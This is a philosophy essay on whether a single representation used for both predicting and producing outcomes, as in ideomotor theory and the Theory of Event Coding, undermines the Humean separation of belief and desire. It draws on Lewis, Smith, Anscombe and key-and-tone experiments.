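# Shared codes for perception and action and the Humean separation of belief and desire

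## What Humeans keep apart, and how a shared code could threaten it

The Humean theory of motivation is the view that action requires a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring that outcome about, and that neither kind of state reduces to the other. It is named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In some theories of the mind and some machine-learning systems, a single representation of an outcome is used both to predict it and to bring it about, which seems hard to reconcile with a separation between belief and desire.

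An agent sits at two keys and has learned that the right key produces a high tone and the left key a low one. The same representation of the high tone is active when she expects to hear it and when she presses the right key in order to hear it. Psychologists call such a representation an effect code, and they study it in ideomotor experiments on how anticipating the effect of a movement helps to select the movement. On the Humean view, expecting the high tone and wanting it are different states, and she could be in either without the other. If her brain has only one representation for both, we can reasonably ask where the difference lies.

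### Desire plus belief

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1996), the American philosopher David Lewis points out that Hume's passions can be quite calm, so "desire" is the better word, and he takes reason to be whatever regulates belief. On this more modest reading, Hume's slogan means that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs.

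Donald Davidson gave the idea its modern form in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that the reason for which someone acts consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and that the two together cause the action. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) defends a principle that *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) traces back to Davidson. The principle is that an agent has a motivating reason to do something if and only if she desires some further thing and believes that she would get it by acting in that way, and the desire and belief are suitably related. A motivating reason explains an action, whether or not it justifies it. In the tone case, the agent wants to hear the high tone, believes that pressing the right key would produce it, puts the two together and presses the key.

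This example involves two beliefs. One is about means (the right key would produce the high tone), and the other is a forecast (the high tone is about to sound). To explain the key press, the Humean needs the belief about means. But the effect code represents the tone itself, and it seems to merge the forecast with desire. The belief about means may well lie elsewhere, for instance in the learned link between the tone and the key.

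Humeans disagree about the details. Sinhababu doubts that every action needs a belief about means, since someone who wants to move his hand, and moves it, hardly seems to need the belief that by moving his hand he would move his hand. He also wants the theory to rule out reasoning that starts from beliefs alone and ends in a new desire, which Smith allows. But Humeans agree that desire is necessary for action and that belief by itself is not enough. They also agree that beliefs and desires are what Hume called "distinct existences", meaning that neither implies the existence of the other. Sinhababu supports this with the nearly commonsense observation that people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if their desires differ, and vice versa.

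### From goals to direction of fit

Smith's arguments that motivation requires desire are the usual place to start, although *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit's reply to Smith, denies that they settle the matter. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the main one. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and to be in such a state is to desire. So every motivating reason includes a desire.

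The distinction between belief and desire depends on the notion of fit, which is usually explained with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end, the two lists may be identical. But suppose both say "butter" and the man has margarine in his basket. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he should go back for butter rather than change his list. The detective should cross out "butter" and write "margarine", because his mistake is in the record.

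A belief, like the detective's record, should change when it doesn't match the world. Philosophers call this a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit because, as with the shopping list, a mismatch calls for changing the world.

Anscombe's story is about where a mistake lies, so it is about norms. Smith wanted something that a psychologist could in principle observe, so he described what a state tends to do. In his version, which Bromwich quotes, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its owner perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes its owner to make *p* true. If the agent presses the right key and hears the low tone, her belief that the high tone is sounding should disappear, but her desire for the high tone should remain, and she may press again or try the other key.

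The last step of Smith's argument assumes that no belief could also be a state that the world must fit. Smith thought that a single state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, since it would have to vanish and persist on the same occasion. A code that serves as both forecast and goal seems, at first, to be such a state.

### Any values with any credences

Lewis gave the separation a sharper form in *Desire as belief* (1988). He stated the Humean thesis as the claim that we are moved entirely by desire, and he worked within decision theory, where two functions represent a rational agent's state of mind. C gives each proposition a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and V gives each proposition a number for how desirable it is. Hájek and Pettit observe in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that decision theory as it stands is compatible with Hume, because it does not require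 anyone with certain beliefs to have any particular desire.

The independence claim is that any values can go with any credences. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, finds two commitments in Lewis's Humeanism. The first is that a rational agent's beliefs do not fix her desires. The second is that rational agents who started from the same credences and saw the same evidence can still value different things. For example, two people may both be 90 per cent sure that the right key gives the high tone, and neither has made an error if one loves the sound and the other cannot stand it.

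In this claim, "values" has to mean the agent's basic preferences among complete outcomes, because how much she wants to press the right key depends on what she thinks the key does. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, writes these preferences as a separate function and holds them constant while the credences change.

Lewis argued against the view that desiring something is believing it to be good, or at least that the belief and the desire always go together. He wrote this view as V(A) = C(A°), where V(A) is how desirable A is, C is credence, and A° is the proposition that A is good. His argument assumes Invariance, the principle that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Together with the equation, Invariance implies that C(A°|A), the credence in A° given A, always equals C(A°), but ordinary learning can make the two differ.

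Let A be "the high tone sounds", and suppose the agent divides her credence equally among the four combinations of A, A° and their negations. C(A°) and C(A°|A) are then both one half. If she learns only that at least one of A and A° is true, she rules out the combination in which both are false and gives the other three a third each. C(A°) rises to two thirds, while C(A°|A) stays at one half. The equation therefore cannot hold both before and after she learns this.

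Philosophers still dispute the argument. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance as inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using, though they also offer their own counterexample to the simple equation. Campbell grants Invariance but objects that A° is not independent of A in the way the four-way split assumes. Hájek and Pettit argue that the anti-Humean can escape the argument if what counts as good can vary with the agent's state of mind.

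All of them are arguing about the belief that the tone is *good*. The effect code raises a cruder possibility, that *expecting* the tone is already wanting it. The corresponding equation, V(A) = C(A), fails even without assuming Invariance. In Lewis's theory, the value of a proposition that is certain to be true (that the high tone either sounds or does not) is the average of the values of the two alternatives, weighted by their credences. Suppose the agent's credence in the high tone is 0.9. If value equals credence, the certain proposition should have a value of 1, but the weighted average is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. So strength of desire cannot equal strength of expectation for every proposition, at least in an agent who obeys this theory. A shared code might still link the two for particular outcomes, or in some looser way.

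### What "one representation does both" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they differ a good deal in how much trouble they would make for a Humean.

The mildest is the shared-vehicle claim, that the same vehicle carries "high tone" in the agent's forecast and in her goal. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content, such as a pattern of neural activity or a string of numbers in a computer's memory.

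A stronger claim is that nothing could change how the code works as a forecast without changing how it works as a goal, or vice versa. This directly contradicts the independence claim, at least for the outcomes that such codes represent.

The strongest claim is that there is only one type of attitude, which "belief" and "desire" both name or loosely describe. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi consider a version of this claim in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), where they ask whether belief and desire are necessarily distinct or whether desire might be a kind of belief.

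A shared vehicle does not imply locked roles, because a role is distinct from what fills it. If one member of a small club is both its secretary and its treasurer, the club can relieve her of the accounts while she goes on taking the minutes. Williams makes the same point about decision theory, which on one understanding describes belief-type and desire-type roles that jointly make sense of action. The formalism does not settle what fills these roles, so it leaves open the possibility that some beliefs play the desire role.

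If perception and action share a code, whether expectation and motivation must change together depends on how the rest of the system works. Suppose that only the activation level of the code for the high tone can vary, and that this level determines both how surprised the agent would be by a low tone and how strongly she is disposed to press the right key. Then anything that strengthened her expectation would also strengthen her disposition to press the key. Suppose instead that the code connects to her hearing by some pathways and to her hand by others, and that her current likes and dislikes adjust only the pathways to the hand. There is still one code, but her disposition to press the key can now change while her expectation stays the same. Finding that the same neurons are active in perception and action would not show which of these arrangements the brain has.

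The step from locked roles to a single attitude is harder to judge. A seesaw is one plank, so its ends must move together, but one end being up is not the same as the other end being up. Bradley and Stefánsson also distinguish several ways in which belief and desire might go together. Rationality might require them to match, they might necessarily match in everyone, rational or not, or they might be the same state.

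Hájek and Pettit quote Lewis as treating the claim that desires are necessarily connected to beliefs as equivalent to the claim that some states have a "double role" as both belief and desire. His view has some merit if, as Piller reports in *Doing What Is Best*, he thought that the rational relations among attitudes are part of what makes them the attitudes they are. If we count states by their roles, and two roles could never occur separately, we have little reason to count two states. But someone who thinks that belief and desire answer to different standards of correctness, as Anscombe's two lists do, can still count two.

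### The same question in a probability model

Machine learning has versions of the tone case in which the numbers are explicit, and three terms can describe them. The first is "generative model", a probability distribution over the things that can vary in a situation, here which key the agent presses and which tone follows. It is called generative because sampling from it generates made-up but plausible episodes.

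Conditioning means fixing one of those things and working out how probable the rest should then be. Hájek and Pettit write the rule for learning as C<sub>new</sub>(X) = C(X|E), so after learning E, the agent's credence in X becomes her old credence in X given E. If she presses each key half the time, and each key gives its usual tone 90 per cent of the time, conditioning on the high tone gives a probability of 0.9 that she pressed the right key.

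A policy is a rule or distribution that specifies which action to take in which situation. For example, "When the high tone is the target, press the right key with probability 0.9" is a policy. The 0.9 could be the same number that conditioning has just produced, in which case one calculation is used both to infer which key she pressed and to choose which key to press.

### Two tests

The vehicle alone does not settle whether the roles are locked together, so the useful evidence comes from changing something and seeing what else changes. In decision theory, the expected value of pressing a key depends on two things that could be changed: how likely each tone is after the press, and how much the agent values each tone. *Supposition and Choice*, borrowing a distinction from Richard Jeffrey, calls a change in expected value "doxastic" if it comes from a change in belief and "valuational" if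 it comes from a change in the underlying values. There is a test for each kind of change.

In the evidence test, a state behaves like a belief if it weakens when observation contradicts it, and like a desire if it holds firm and redirects the agent's movements. Suppose that the agent values the high tone at 1 and the low tone at 0, so that pressing the right key is worth 0.9 to her and pressing the left key 0.1. An experimenter then secretly swaps the wires. She keeps pressing the right key and mostly hears the low tone. Her forecast of a high tone after the right key should fall from 0.9 towards 0.1. Her liking for the high tone should not weaken, and it should lead her to press the left key instead.

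The value test makes the outcome unwanted without changing the forecast, to see whether the state's influence on action changes. The experimenter leaves the wiring alone and plays the high tone until the agent is sick of it and values it at −1. She still expects it after the right key with probability 0.9. The right key is now worth −0.9 to her and the left key −0.1, so if her desires control the code's influence on her hand, she should switch to the left key. If the mere thought of the high tone still draws her hand to the right key, the code is moving her without a desire for what it represents. A Humean could reply that such a movement is a slip or a habit, and that the theory is only about actions people do for reasons. That reply is easier to accept for a twitch of the finger than for a long, flexible course of behaviour.

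If the code's forecast changes while the liking stays the same, or the code stops guiding the hand while the forecast stays the same, then its two roles are separable, even if the same neurons or numbers carry out both. If every attempt to change one role also changes the other, distinguishing the code as a vehicle from the roles it plays is no longer enough for a Humean to keep belief and desire apart.

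## How one code can both register and produce an event

An effect code can move a hand only after learning. Hommel (2022), in *GOALIATH*, illustrates this with someone who grasps a cup for the first time. On the ideomotor view, her first grasp is a movement without a goal. While the motor pattern for her right hand is still active, she sees and feels the result, which activates codes for *grasp* and *cup*. Because the codes and the motor pattern are active together, they become linked, and activating one then tends to activate the others. When she later imagines grasping the cup, she activates the two codes, and activation spreads from them to the motor pattern that produced that effect before.

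The agent at the two keys goes through the same steps. She presses the right key for no particular reason and hears the high tone. Once the link has formed, activating the code for the tone helps to start the press. The tone becomes a possible goal for her only because she finds out that her hand can produce it.

The American psychologist William James gave an early version of this idea in 1890. He thought that envisioning an action triggers it to some extent, and he was more interested in how a movement feels to the person making it than in tones or lights. Hommel instead attributes the triggering to activation of the effect code, because he finds little evidence that conscious experience contributes much to the control of action. The code can be active with or without a thought of the effect, so evidence that it was active doesn't show that the person was thinking about the effect, let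 alone wanting it.

### One format for what we perceive and what we plan

It is not obvious how a code for something heard could affect the muscles. Since the nineteenth century, many psychologists had divided the path from stimulus to movement into stages. In this account, as Hommel (2009) describes it, action is a consequence of sensory processing and not its precursor, so some intermediate stage has to translate what the person perceives into a motor command.

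In papers of 1990 and 1997, the German psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposed the common coding hypothesis, which holds that perception and action planning represent events in the same format, so each can affect the other directly, without translation. Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding* that the shared codes represent things in the world, such as a tone in the room or a key going down. Eardrum vibrations and muscle tension matter only as raw material for these codes.

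Hommel and colleagues developed the hypothesis into the Theory of Event Coding in 2001. Its basic units are feature codes, such as *left* or *high-pitched*. Different events share many features, so the brain has to bind together those that belong to one event, and Hommel calls the result an event file. The event file for the agent's key press might bind *right*, *press* and *high-pitched* to a motor pattern. The same feature codes also enter event files for things she only perceives.

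If binding occurs, a *left* code that already belongs to a planned movement should be harder to use for perceiving something else on the left. To test this, experimenters have people plan a left or right key press and hold it back. An arrow then flashes, and the participants later report which way it pointed. Janczyk and colleagues repeated this experiment with 120 people, who correctly identified 56.8 per cent of the arrows that matched the planned press and 62.6 per cent of those that pointed the other way. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

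The task also affects how much each feature counts. An adult probably has thousands of event files that contain *left*, and searching them all would take far too long in a reaction-time experiment. Hommel assumes that instructions raise the activation of the permitted responses, or the weight of the input to them, so that only two key presses compete. Instructions can also affect learning. Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020), in *Ideomotor Action*, describe an experiment by Eder and Dignath in which people told to learn the effects of their actions, or to produce them on purpose, formed links between the actions and the effects. People told to ignore the effects, or just to attend to them, did not. So what someone is trying to do can affect whether the link that an effect code relies on forms in the first place.

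### Keys and tones in the laboratory

The agent at the two keys is a simplified version of the participants in four experiments that Elsner and Hommel reported in *Effect anticipation and action control* (2001). In the first phase, participants chose freely between a left and a right key. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone, and the experimenters told participants that the tones were irrelevant. After about 200 presses, a second phase began in which a tone came before each press. In the forced-choice version, participants who had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it were faster than those who had to use the opposite key. In the free-choice versions, participants could press either key after a tone, and they more often chose the one that had produced it.

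It is uncertain how large and how automatic this effect is. Sun and colleagues ran a free-choice version with 47 people and 300 presses in the first phase. They told half the participants that each key caused its tone and told the other half nothing about the tones. The uninstructed group chose the key that matched the tone 61.5 per cent of the time and the instructed group 70.0 per cent, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Matching choices were no faster than the others (502 against 504 milliseconds in the uninstructed group).

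The averages also don't show how much participants differed. Most were close to chance, but a considerable number had a very large bias, and a few matched almost every tone to its old key. Since 85 per cent of participants could say afterwards which key had made which tone, some may have noticed the pattern and followed it on purpose.

A forced choice leaves less room for that, and the effect largely disappeared when people had to make one. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had 47 people respond under both rules, one after the other. Responses under the old pairing were about 3 milliseconds *slower* on average, and the data were about 8.5 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one in the predicted direction. In the first block alone, people using the reversed rule made more errors, roughly 3 to 4 per cent against 1 to 2. But people who switched from the reversed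 rule back to the original pairing also made more errors in their second block, so the change of rule may have caused the extra errors. Two further experiments, in which a separate cue indicated which key to press while a tone played, also gave no convincing sign of the effect.

This does not mean the original finding was a fluke. Janczyk and colleagues repeated six classic studies, including one of Elsner and Hommel's free-choice experiments, in four German laboratories. They consistently obtained the most important results, though the effects were considerably smaller than originally reported.

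These experiments show that, after learning, hearing a tone can bias someone who is about to press a key towards the key that used to produce it. The participants were already there to press keys, and nobody had given them a reason to want either tone. The bias therefore doesn't show that they were trying to produce the tone, or that people normally choose a movement by activating the code for its effect.

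The tones also came from a loudspeaker, whereas a goal has to influence action before the effect exists. Paelecke and Kunde (2007) distinguish experiments in which an external stimulus activates effect codes from those in which the activation comes from within. One of the six studies that Janczyk and colleagues repeated is of the second kind. Participants pressed one of four keys in a row according to the colour of a circle, and each press lit up a square on the screen. They were 15 milliseconds slower when the square was two positions away from the key than when it was at the matching position. The square lit up only *after* the press, so its position could affect their speed only if something in the participants had anticipated it. This is better evidence that anticipated effects influence action, although the squares were a by-product of the task and participants did not need to want them.

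### What exactly is shared?

"Common code" could mean that perception and action planning only share a format, as two books can share an alphabet. It could mean that they draw on the same feature codes, so that an agent uses the same code for *high-pitched* when she hears a tone and when she plans to produce it. Or it could mean that a single token state, a particular activation at a particular moment, is both her expecting the tone and her aiming at it. Only the third reading would directly give us one state where Humeans hold that there are two, a belief and a desire.

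Hommel clearly means more than a shared format. The Theory of Event Coding has no separate compartments for perceptual experience and action plans, and he regards the difference between perceiving and acting as a difference in which side of an event we emphasise. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Elsner and Hommel's result would be the same if the brain had one code for hearing the tone and another for planning it, with a strong connection between the two. Brain imaging doesn't settle whether there is one code or two either. Areas that respond to faces become active before people make a movement that brings up a picture of a face, but two sets of neurons in one area could produce this activity, and Hommel grants that it may be a by-product with no causal role. The arrow experiment is more relevant, because competition for a feature suggests that there is only one code to compete for.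 However, the effect is small, and two codes that inhibit each other could produce the same competition.

There is also reason to doubt that one token state could perform all the functions of an effect code at once. Ziessler and Nattkemper (2011) list three such functions in the control of movement: selecting the action, testing the motor program before it runs, and monitoring how the action goes. Hommel cites findings that people who press the wrong key often press the right one immediately afterwards, and that even when they don't, they slow down on the next trial. To monitor her action and notice an error, the agent has to compare the low tone she hears with the high tone she expected. Both tones may be represented in the same feature codes, but the brain has to keep track of which was heard and which was expected.

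The most plausible reading, then, is the shared-vehicle claim, with the brain using the same codes again and again in different states.

### "This key makes this tone" and "tone, so this key"

The link between the tone and the key press can be read in two directions. From press to tone, it is something like "this key produces this tone", which is the belief about means that a Humean needs. From tone to press, it is more like "tone, so press this key", which is a tendency to act rather than a belief, and can be useful or annoying but not true or false.

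Neither reading implies the other. Hommel and Eder (2024) give an example in *Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think*. Even if pressing a left key produces a sound, it does not follow that anyone who hears the sound should press the key.

The two directions can also differ in probability. Suppose the agent has pressed the right key 10 times and heard the high tone every time, and a neighbour's radio has played the same tone another 90 times. The probability of the tone given the press is 1. The probability that she has just pressed the key, given the tone, is 10 in 100, or 0.1. A belief about means concerns the first probability, whereas outcome-conditioned models in machine learning choose actions using the second kind. A link with the same strength in both directions cannot represent both probabilities.

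The tone could be linked to the finger movement, the key or both, and most experiments don't separate them. Hoffmann, Lenhard and colleagues (2009) did, by changing which hand worked which key between learning and test for half of their participants. Both links contributed to the results, and the link with the key contributed more in the forced-choice test. A link with the key is a little closer to "this key produces this tone" than a bare connection between a sound and some muscles would be.

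An active effect code is also not, by itself, a belief that the tone will occur, since hearing or imagining the tone activates the code. In the second phase of Elsner and Hommel's experiment, the code was active because the tone had just sounded. Hommel and Eder also cite experiments in which effects primed the matching response even though people did not consciously perceive them. It would be strange to conclude from this that those people were making a prediction.

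For an active code to count as a forecast, something has to compare it with what happens next. Ideomotor theory explains little about this comparison, so Hommel combines it with comparator models, in which the brain compares the expected result of a movement with the feedback and registers the difference as an error. In the combined account, the same effect code helps to select the press and then serves as the standard for judging the result. The evidence test applies to the second use. A mismatch can change what the agent expects from the right key, but the mechanism does not require her interest in the high tone to change with it.

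### Associations or causal models

Custers (2023), in *Thoughts About Actions and Outcomes*, argues that people in these experiments may be using a causal model of what their actions do, rather than relying on associations alone. According to Hommel and Eder's reply, Custers thinks that participants form propositions such as "if I press this key, then this sound will occur" and build them into a causal model that influences what they do in the test. He also objects that a fixed association would be of little use, since the same keystroke may produce a letter on a screen, a note on a piano or the ring of a doorbell.

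The split among Sun's participants fits this account well, because some people adopt a strategy and others don't. *The role of modal and amodal representations*, a University of Bremen thesis, found a similar two-humped distribution in the control groups of three experiments and suggests that it could indicate propositional knowledge.

Hommel and Eder reply that Custers has attacked an outdated theory. People can learn what an action does from a single pairing, from watching others or from verbal instruction, and none of this contradicts the modern ideomotor view. They add that the priming effect survives a demanding second task and occurs in infants and non-human animals, which have little capacity for propositional reasoning. They also mention completely paralysed patients who could answer factual questions through a brain-computer interface but could no longer produce voluntary actions.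 Finally, they argue that propositions running only from key to tone can't explain why a tone should prompt a press, while propositions running both ways are hard to distinguish from associations.

Infants, animals and unnoticed effects provide good evidence that associations exist and can prime movements. This evidence doesn't show that associations produce the choices of an adult who knows which key makes which tone. The paralysed patients show at most that knowing facts is not enough for acting, which Custers can accept.

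The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Someone who has to press keys at random, and who remembers which tone goes with which key, may find "answer each tone with its own key" a convenient rule. The rule need not follow logically from anything she believes. Hommel and Eder ask why people would use such knowledge when it often makes their performance worse. That is a fair question about forced choices, but Sun and colleagues had such trouble finding the effect in those tasks.

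The two positions are fairly close. Custers argues that causal models can produce such actions, not that associations never do, and Hommel and Eder accept that strategies can outcompete the influence of irrelevant effects. The difference still matters to a Humean because a causal model would contain a recognisable belief about means, separate from the effect code. An association would serve part of the same function, but it could not be true or false. Neither explains why the agent would want the high tone.

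### Where wanting comes in

A hungry person and a full one can respond differently to the same plate of food. Hommel treats this as a problem for any theory that explains action by effect codes alone. He notes that even an action that a stimulus triggers directly could come with an anticipation of its outcome and a check on whether the outcome occurred. A creature that acted only in this way would predict outcomes and register its errors, but we would have little reason to say that it wanted anything.

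His solution is to treat goals as selection criteria. Suppose someone has to grasp a cup quickly and with little effort. The features *grasp*, *cup*, *fast* and *easy* activate every event file that contains any of them. She may have grasped cups with her right hand, her left hand and, at some point, her right foot, so all three event files compete. The right-hand file matches the most criteria and is selected. If the only criterion were *grasp*, the three would tie and the choice would be random. If her right hand is full, she can use her left, which is part of Hommel and Eder's answer to the charge that associations make action rigid. Several criteria can also apply at once for unrelated reasons, as when someone who is hungry and wants company invites friends to dinner.

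Several sources activate the criteria. Hunger depends on glucose, insulin and leptin levels, and over time its signals become linked to features such as *edible* and *tasty*. Needs acquired through upbringing, such as a need for achievement, can also support criteria, as can an experimenter's instructions.

This partly puts something like desire back outside the shared code. Hommel discusses Heyes and Dickinson's (1990) proposal that behaviour is goal-directed if it meets a belief criterion (the agent shows knowledge of how the behaviour relates to the outcome) and a desire criterion (the agent shows some sign of wanting the outcome). He finds their definition more demanding than necessary. But he also concludes that the findings on anticipation and error correction cover the usual definition of a goal except for the role of desire, which is why he needs selection criteria. Factors that strengthen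 or weaken these criteria, such as an empty stomach, are not part of the code for any effect.

The criteria, however, are made of the same feature codes as everything else. Hommel's diagram of someone eating shows the code *eat* in two colours, once as part of an event file and once as a selection criterion, but he explains that the two are the same code in different functions. He also assumes that *any* sufficiently active feature code can act as a criterion, whatever activated it. A person who is bad at sensing her hunger may start eating because it is dinner time or because food is in view, and at the level of the code this looks just like eating out of hunger.

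This is awkward for a Humean who expects desires to be stored separately, but much less so for one who identifies a desire by its role, because the difference between hunger and the sight of food can lie in what keeps the code active. A criterion that depends on hunger should weaken once the person has eaten, even if the food is still on the table. It is less clear whether all goals work this way. Hommel admits that psychologists lack a mechanistic explanation of why goals stay active once people commit to them, and he suggests only tentatively that such criteria become part of how people represent themselves. Event files can also record that an action once led to a positive outcome, and devaluation experiments examine whether such a record might keep making the action more likely after the person stops wanting that outcome.

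Some recent ideomotor theorists have also changed what an effect code represents. Hommel and Eder describe a version in which people code an action's outcome as a transition from the present state to the desired one. Someone who wants the ceiling light on aims at the change from dark to light, so she plans to press the switch only if the room is dark. She then has to represent the darkness she sees and the light she wants at the same time. Seeing that the room is dark doesn't weaken her representation of the light as a goal, and it helps get her hand moving towards the switch.

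## Whether a single state can have both directions of fit

Someone who sees a dark room and wants it light has two representations with different contents, and no Humean would object to that. The harder case is a single state with one content that is both the agent's belief that the high tone is sounding and her desire that it should sound. Smith argued that no such state could exist.

### Smith's argument

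The argument has four steps, and the first two are Smith's account of what beliefs and desires tend to do.

1. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when its owner has a perception that not-*p*.
2. A desire that *p* tends to survive the same perception, and disposes its owner to make *p* true.
3. So a state that was both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p* would, on that perception, tend to lapse and also tend to persist.
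4. No state can do both on the same occasion, so no state is both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p*.

In the tone case, if a single state were both the agent's belief and her desire, it would have to disappear when she heard the low tone, but also persist and lead her to press again.

The last step is a little hasty, because a thing can have opposing tendencies without being incoherent. A kite, for example, tends to rise because of the wind and to fall because of its weight. *Against representations with two directions of fit* gives a more careful version of the argument, in which the two tendencies cancel out and the state does not help restore the match between mind and world. This is still a serious problem, because a state that neither gives way to the low tone nor gets the agent to press again functions as neither a belief nor a desire.

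The same paper has an argument for people who understand direction of fit in terms of what *should* change. Suppose one list had to serve as both the shopper's list and the detective's record. It has "butter" on it, but the basket contains margarine. Because the list is a record, someone should change "butter" to "margarine". Because it is also a shopping list, someone should swap the margarine in the basket for butter. If both things happen, the list has "margarine" on it and the basket contains butter, so they still don't match. Correcting both again brings back the original mismatch.

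This result depends on requiring both ends to change. If changing *either* end were acceptable, the match would be easy to restore. Predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain reduces the gap between its predictions and its sensory input, describes perception and action in roughly this way, although Nicholas Shea has argued that the two could share a computation and still differ in direction of fit. But a detective who slips butter into the basket to make his record true has done something wrong, and so has a shopper who crosses out "butter" to save himself a walk. If neither change counted as a mistake for some state, it would be more natural to conclude that the state had no direction of fit than that it had both.

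So Smith's conclusion looks right for a single state with a single content, even if "incoherent" is too strong. But it doesn't rule out the brain using the same code in more than one state. When the agent hears the low tone, the code for the high tone can drop out of her representation of what is sounding but stay active as her goal.

Smith's test also doesn't apply in the second or so before the agent presses the key, because she hears only silence, which doesn't contradict a forecast that the high tone is coming. During that time, a single activation of the code could be both her forecast and her goal without anything she perceives requiring it both to weaken and to persist. But other evidence could create that conflict. Suppose she learned, just before pressing, that someone had swapped the wires. If one activation level measured both her forecast and her wish, she would have to lose interest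 in the tone for no good reason or go on expecting it against the evidence.

### Two directions, two contents

Philosophers call a single state with both directions of fit a "besire", a word that J. E. J. Altham coined in 1986. They usually have moral judgements in mind. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise seems both to have an opinion, which could be mistaken, and to be moved to keep the promise. If the opinion and the motivation are a single state, Humeans are wrong about moral motivation.

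The standard reply to Smith is that the two directions can attach to different contents. *Against representations with two directions of fit* credits this reply to Huw Price, who argued in 1989 that Smith had shown only that a belief that *p* is not a desire that *p*, so a belief that *p* might still be a desire that *q*. Margaret Little later argued similarly in defending the idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge.

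Bromwich illustrates the reply with the belief that adultery is wrong. Someone who holds this belief would give it up if she found a decisive reason to think it false, as we expect of a belief. While she holds it, it disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, not to *make* adultery wrong. What she would stop believing on contrary evidence is therefore different from what she is disposed to bring about, so there is no contradiction.

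In the tone case, the belief-like content would be "if I press right, a high tone follows", and the desire-like content would be "high tone". When the agent presses the right key and hears the low tone, the first should weaken and the second should persist, and these two requirements are consistent.

The reply supports a single state less well for the effect code than for moral judgement, though. If someone stops believing that adultery is wrong, it is at least plausible that she also stops being motivated to be faithful for that reason. In the tone case, we expect an agent who stops believing that the right key gives the high tone to go on wanting the tone. So the observation that makes the combined state coherent also gives us a reason to count two states.

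The split also fails to address the original worry about a shared code, which was that the forecast and the goal had the *same* content. It assigns the belief-like content to the learned link instead of the effect code. The literature on social institutions has a similar problem. When a group collectively accepts that squirrel pelt is money, it represents the pelt as money and thereby makes it money. *Against representations with two directions of fit* points out that splitting the content can't help there, because the group represents and brings about the same thing.

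### Can the two roles come apart?

Smith had a further objection, which applies even if the contents differ. A besire theorist has to claim that the belief-like part and the desire-like part can't occur separately, not just that they usually occur together. A single clear case of someone who had only one would refute her.

His example is depression. He took it to be a fact of ordinary moral experience that depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their evaluative outlook intact. Someone may still believe that she ought to visit a friend in hospital but no longer feel moved to go. Humeans can easily say that she has kept the belief and lost the desire.

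Bromwich replies that we know from ordinary experience only that depressed people *say* they still hold such judgements. She argues that Smith needs to show that they still make and understand them properly. She cites studies in which depression came with irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of oneself, one's surroundings and the future, so she thinks Smith has begged the question.

She is right about the burden of proof, but the clinical evidence seems weaker than she needs. A depressed person can be far too gloomy about her future and still fully understand that she ought to visit her friend. A defender of besires has to show that depression affects that particular judgement whenever the motivation is lost, not just that it affects cognition in general. The defender then risks saying that any judgement that fails to motivate wasn't the original judgement, in which case no example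 could count against the view.

The value test is an easier case because we can check the agent's forecast separately, by asking her to bet on which tone the right key will produce. If she is sick of the high tone and avoids the key, but still bets on the high tone at the same odds as before, it is hard to argue that her forecast has changed along with her desire. Outcome devaluation experiments test whether people and animals behave this way.

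Bromwich also argues for the bolder claim that *all* beliefs can motivate without an independent desire, because believing something involves being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were so. In her example, a researcher named Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered, but she shakes her head when a colleague says so, doesn't infer that any marine turtles are at risk, and isn't surprised to read that they are not. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it.

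Humeans can accept everything in this example. As Bromwich notes, a belief disposes us to act as if its content were true, not to make it true. Two people who both act as if the right key gives the high tone may still differ over whether to press it, so to explain what each person does, we need to know what she wants.

### Doubts about direction of fit itself

Both sides assume that direction of fit marks a real difference between belief and desire. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) doubt that direction of fit can explain this difference.

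They object to Smith's use of a "perception with the content that not-*p*" in his definition. If having such a perception implies believing that not-*p*, Smith has used the notion of belief to explain belief. If it implies only that things *look* that way, the definition gives the wrong results. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Nor would any appearance weaken most people's belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

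Another option is to require that the person treat the perception as *evidence* against *p*. But treating something as evidence means having a belief about it, so the account is again circular. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also discusses this problem, since the state that Smith relies on looks and functions like a belief.

Sobel and Copp also give an example of a desire that behaves like a belief. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. When she sees them start to lose, she stops wanting them to win. A desire should survive that kind of perception, yet Sue really does want them to win while she is cheering.

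Sobel and Copp object to a normative definition, which might seem to avoid these problems because Sue's desire would still be a desire if it *could properly* have survived. They argue that a state is subject to the standards for belief because it is a belief, so those standards can't be what makes it one. Frost (2012) develops a new account of intentional action from Anscombe's original distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance, which philosophers usually interpret as a difference in direction of fit.

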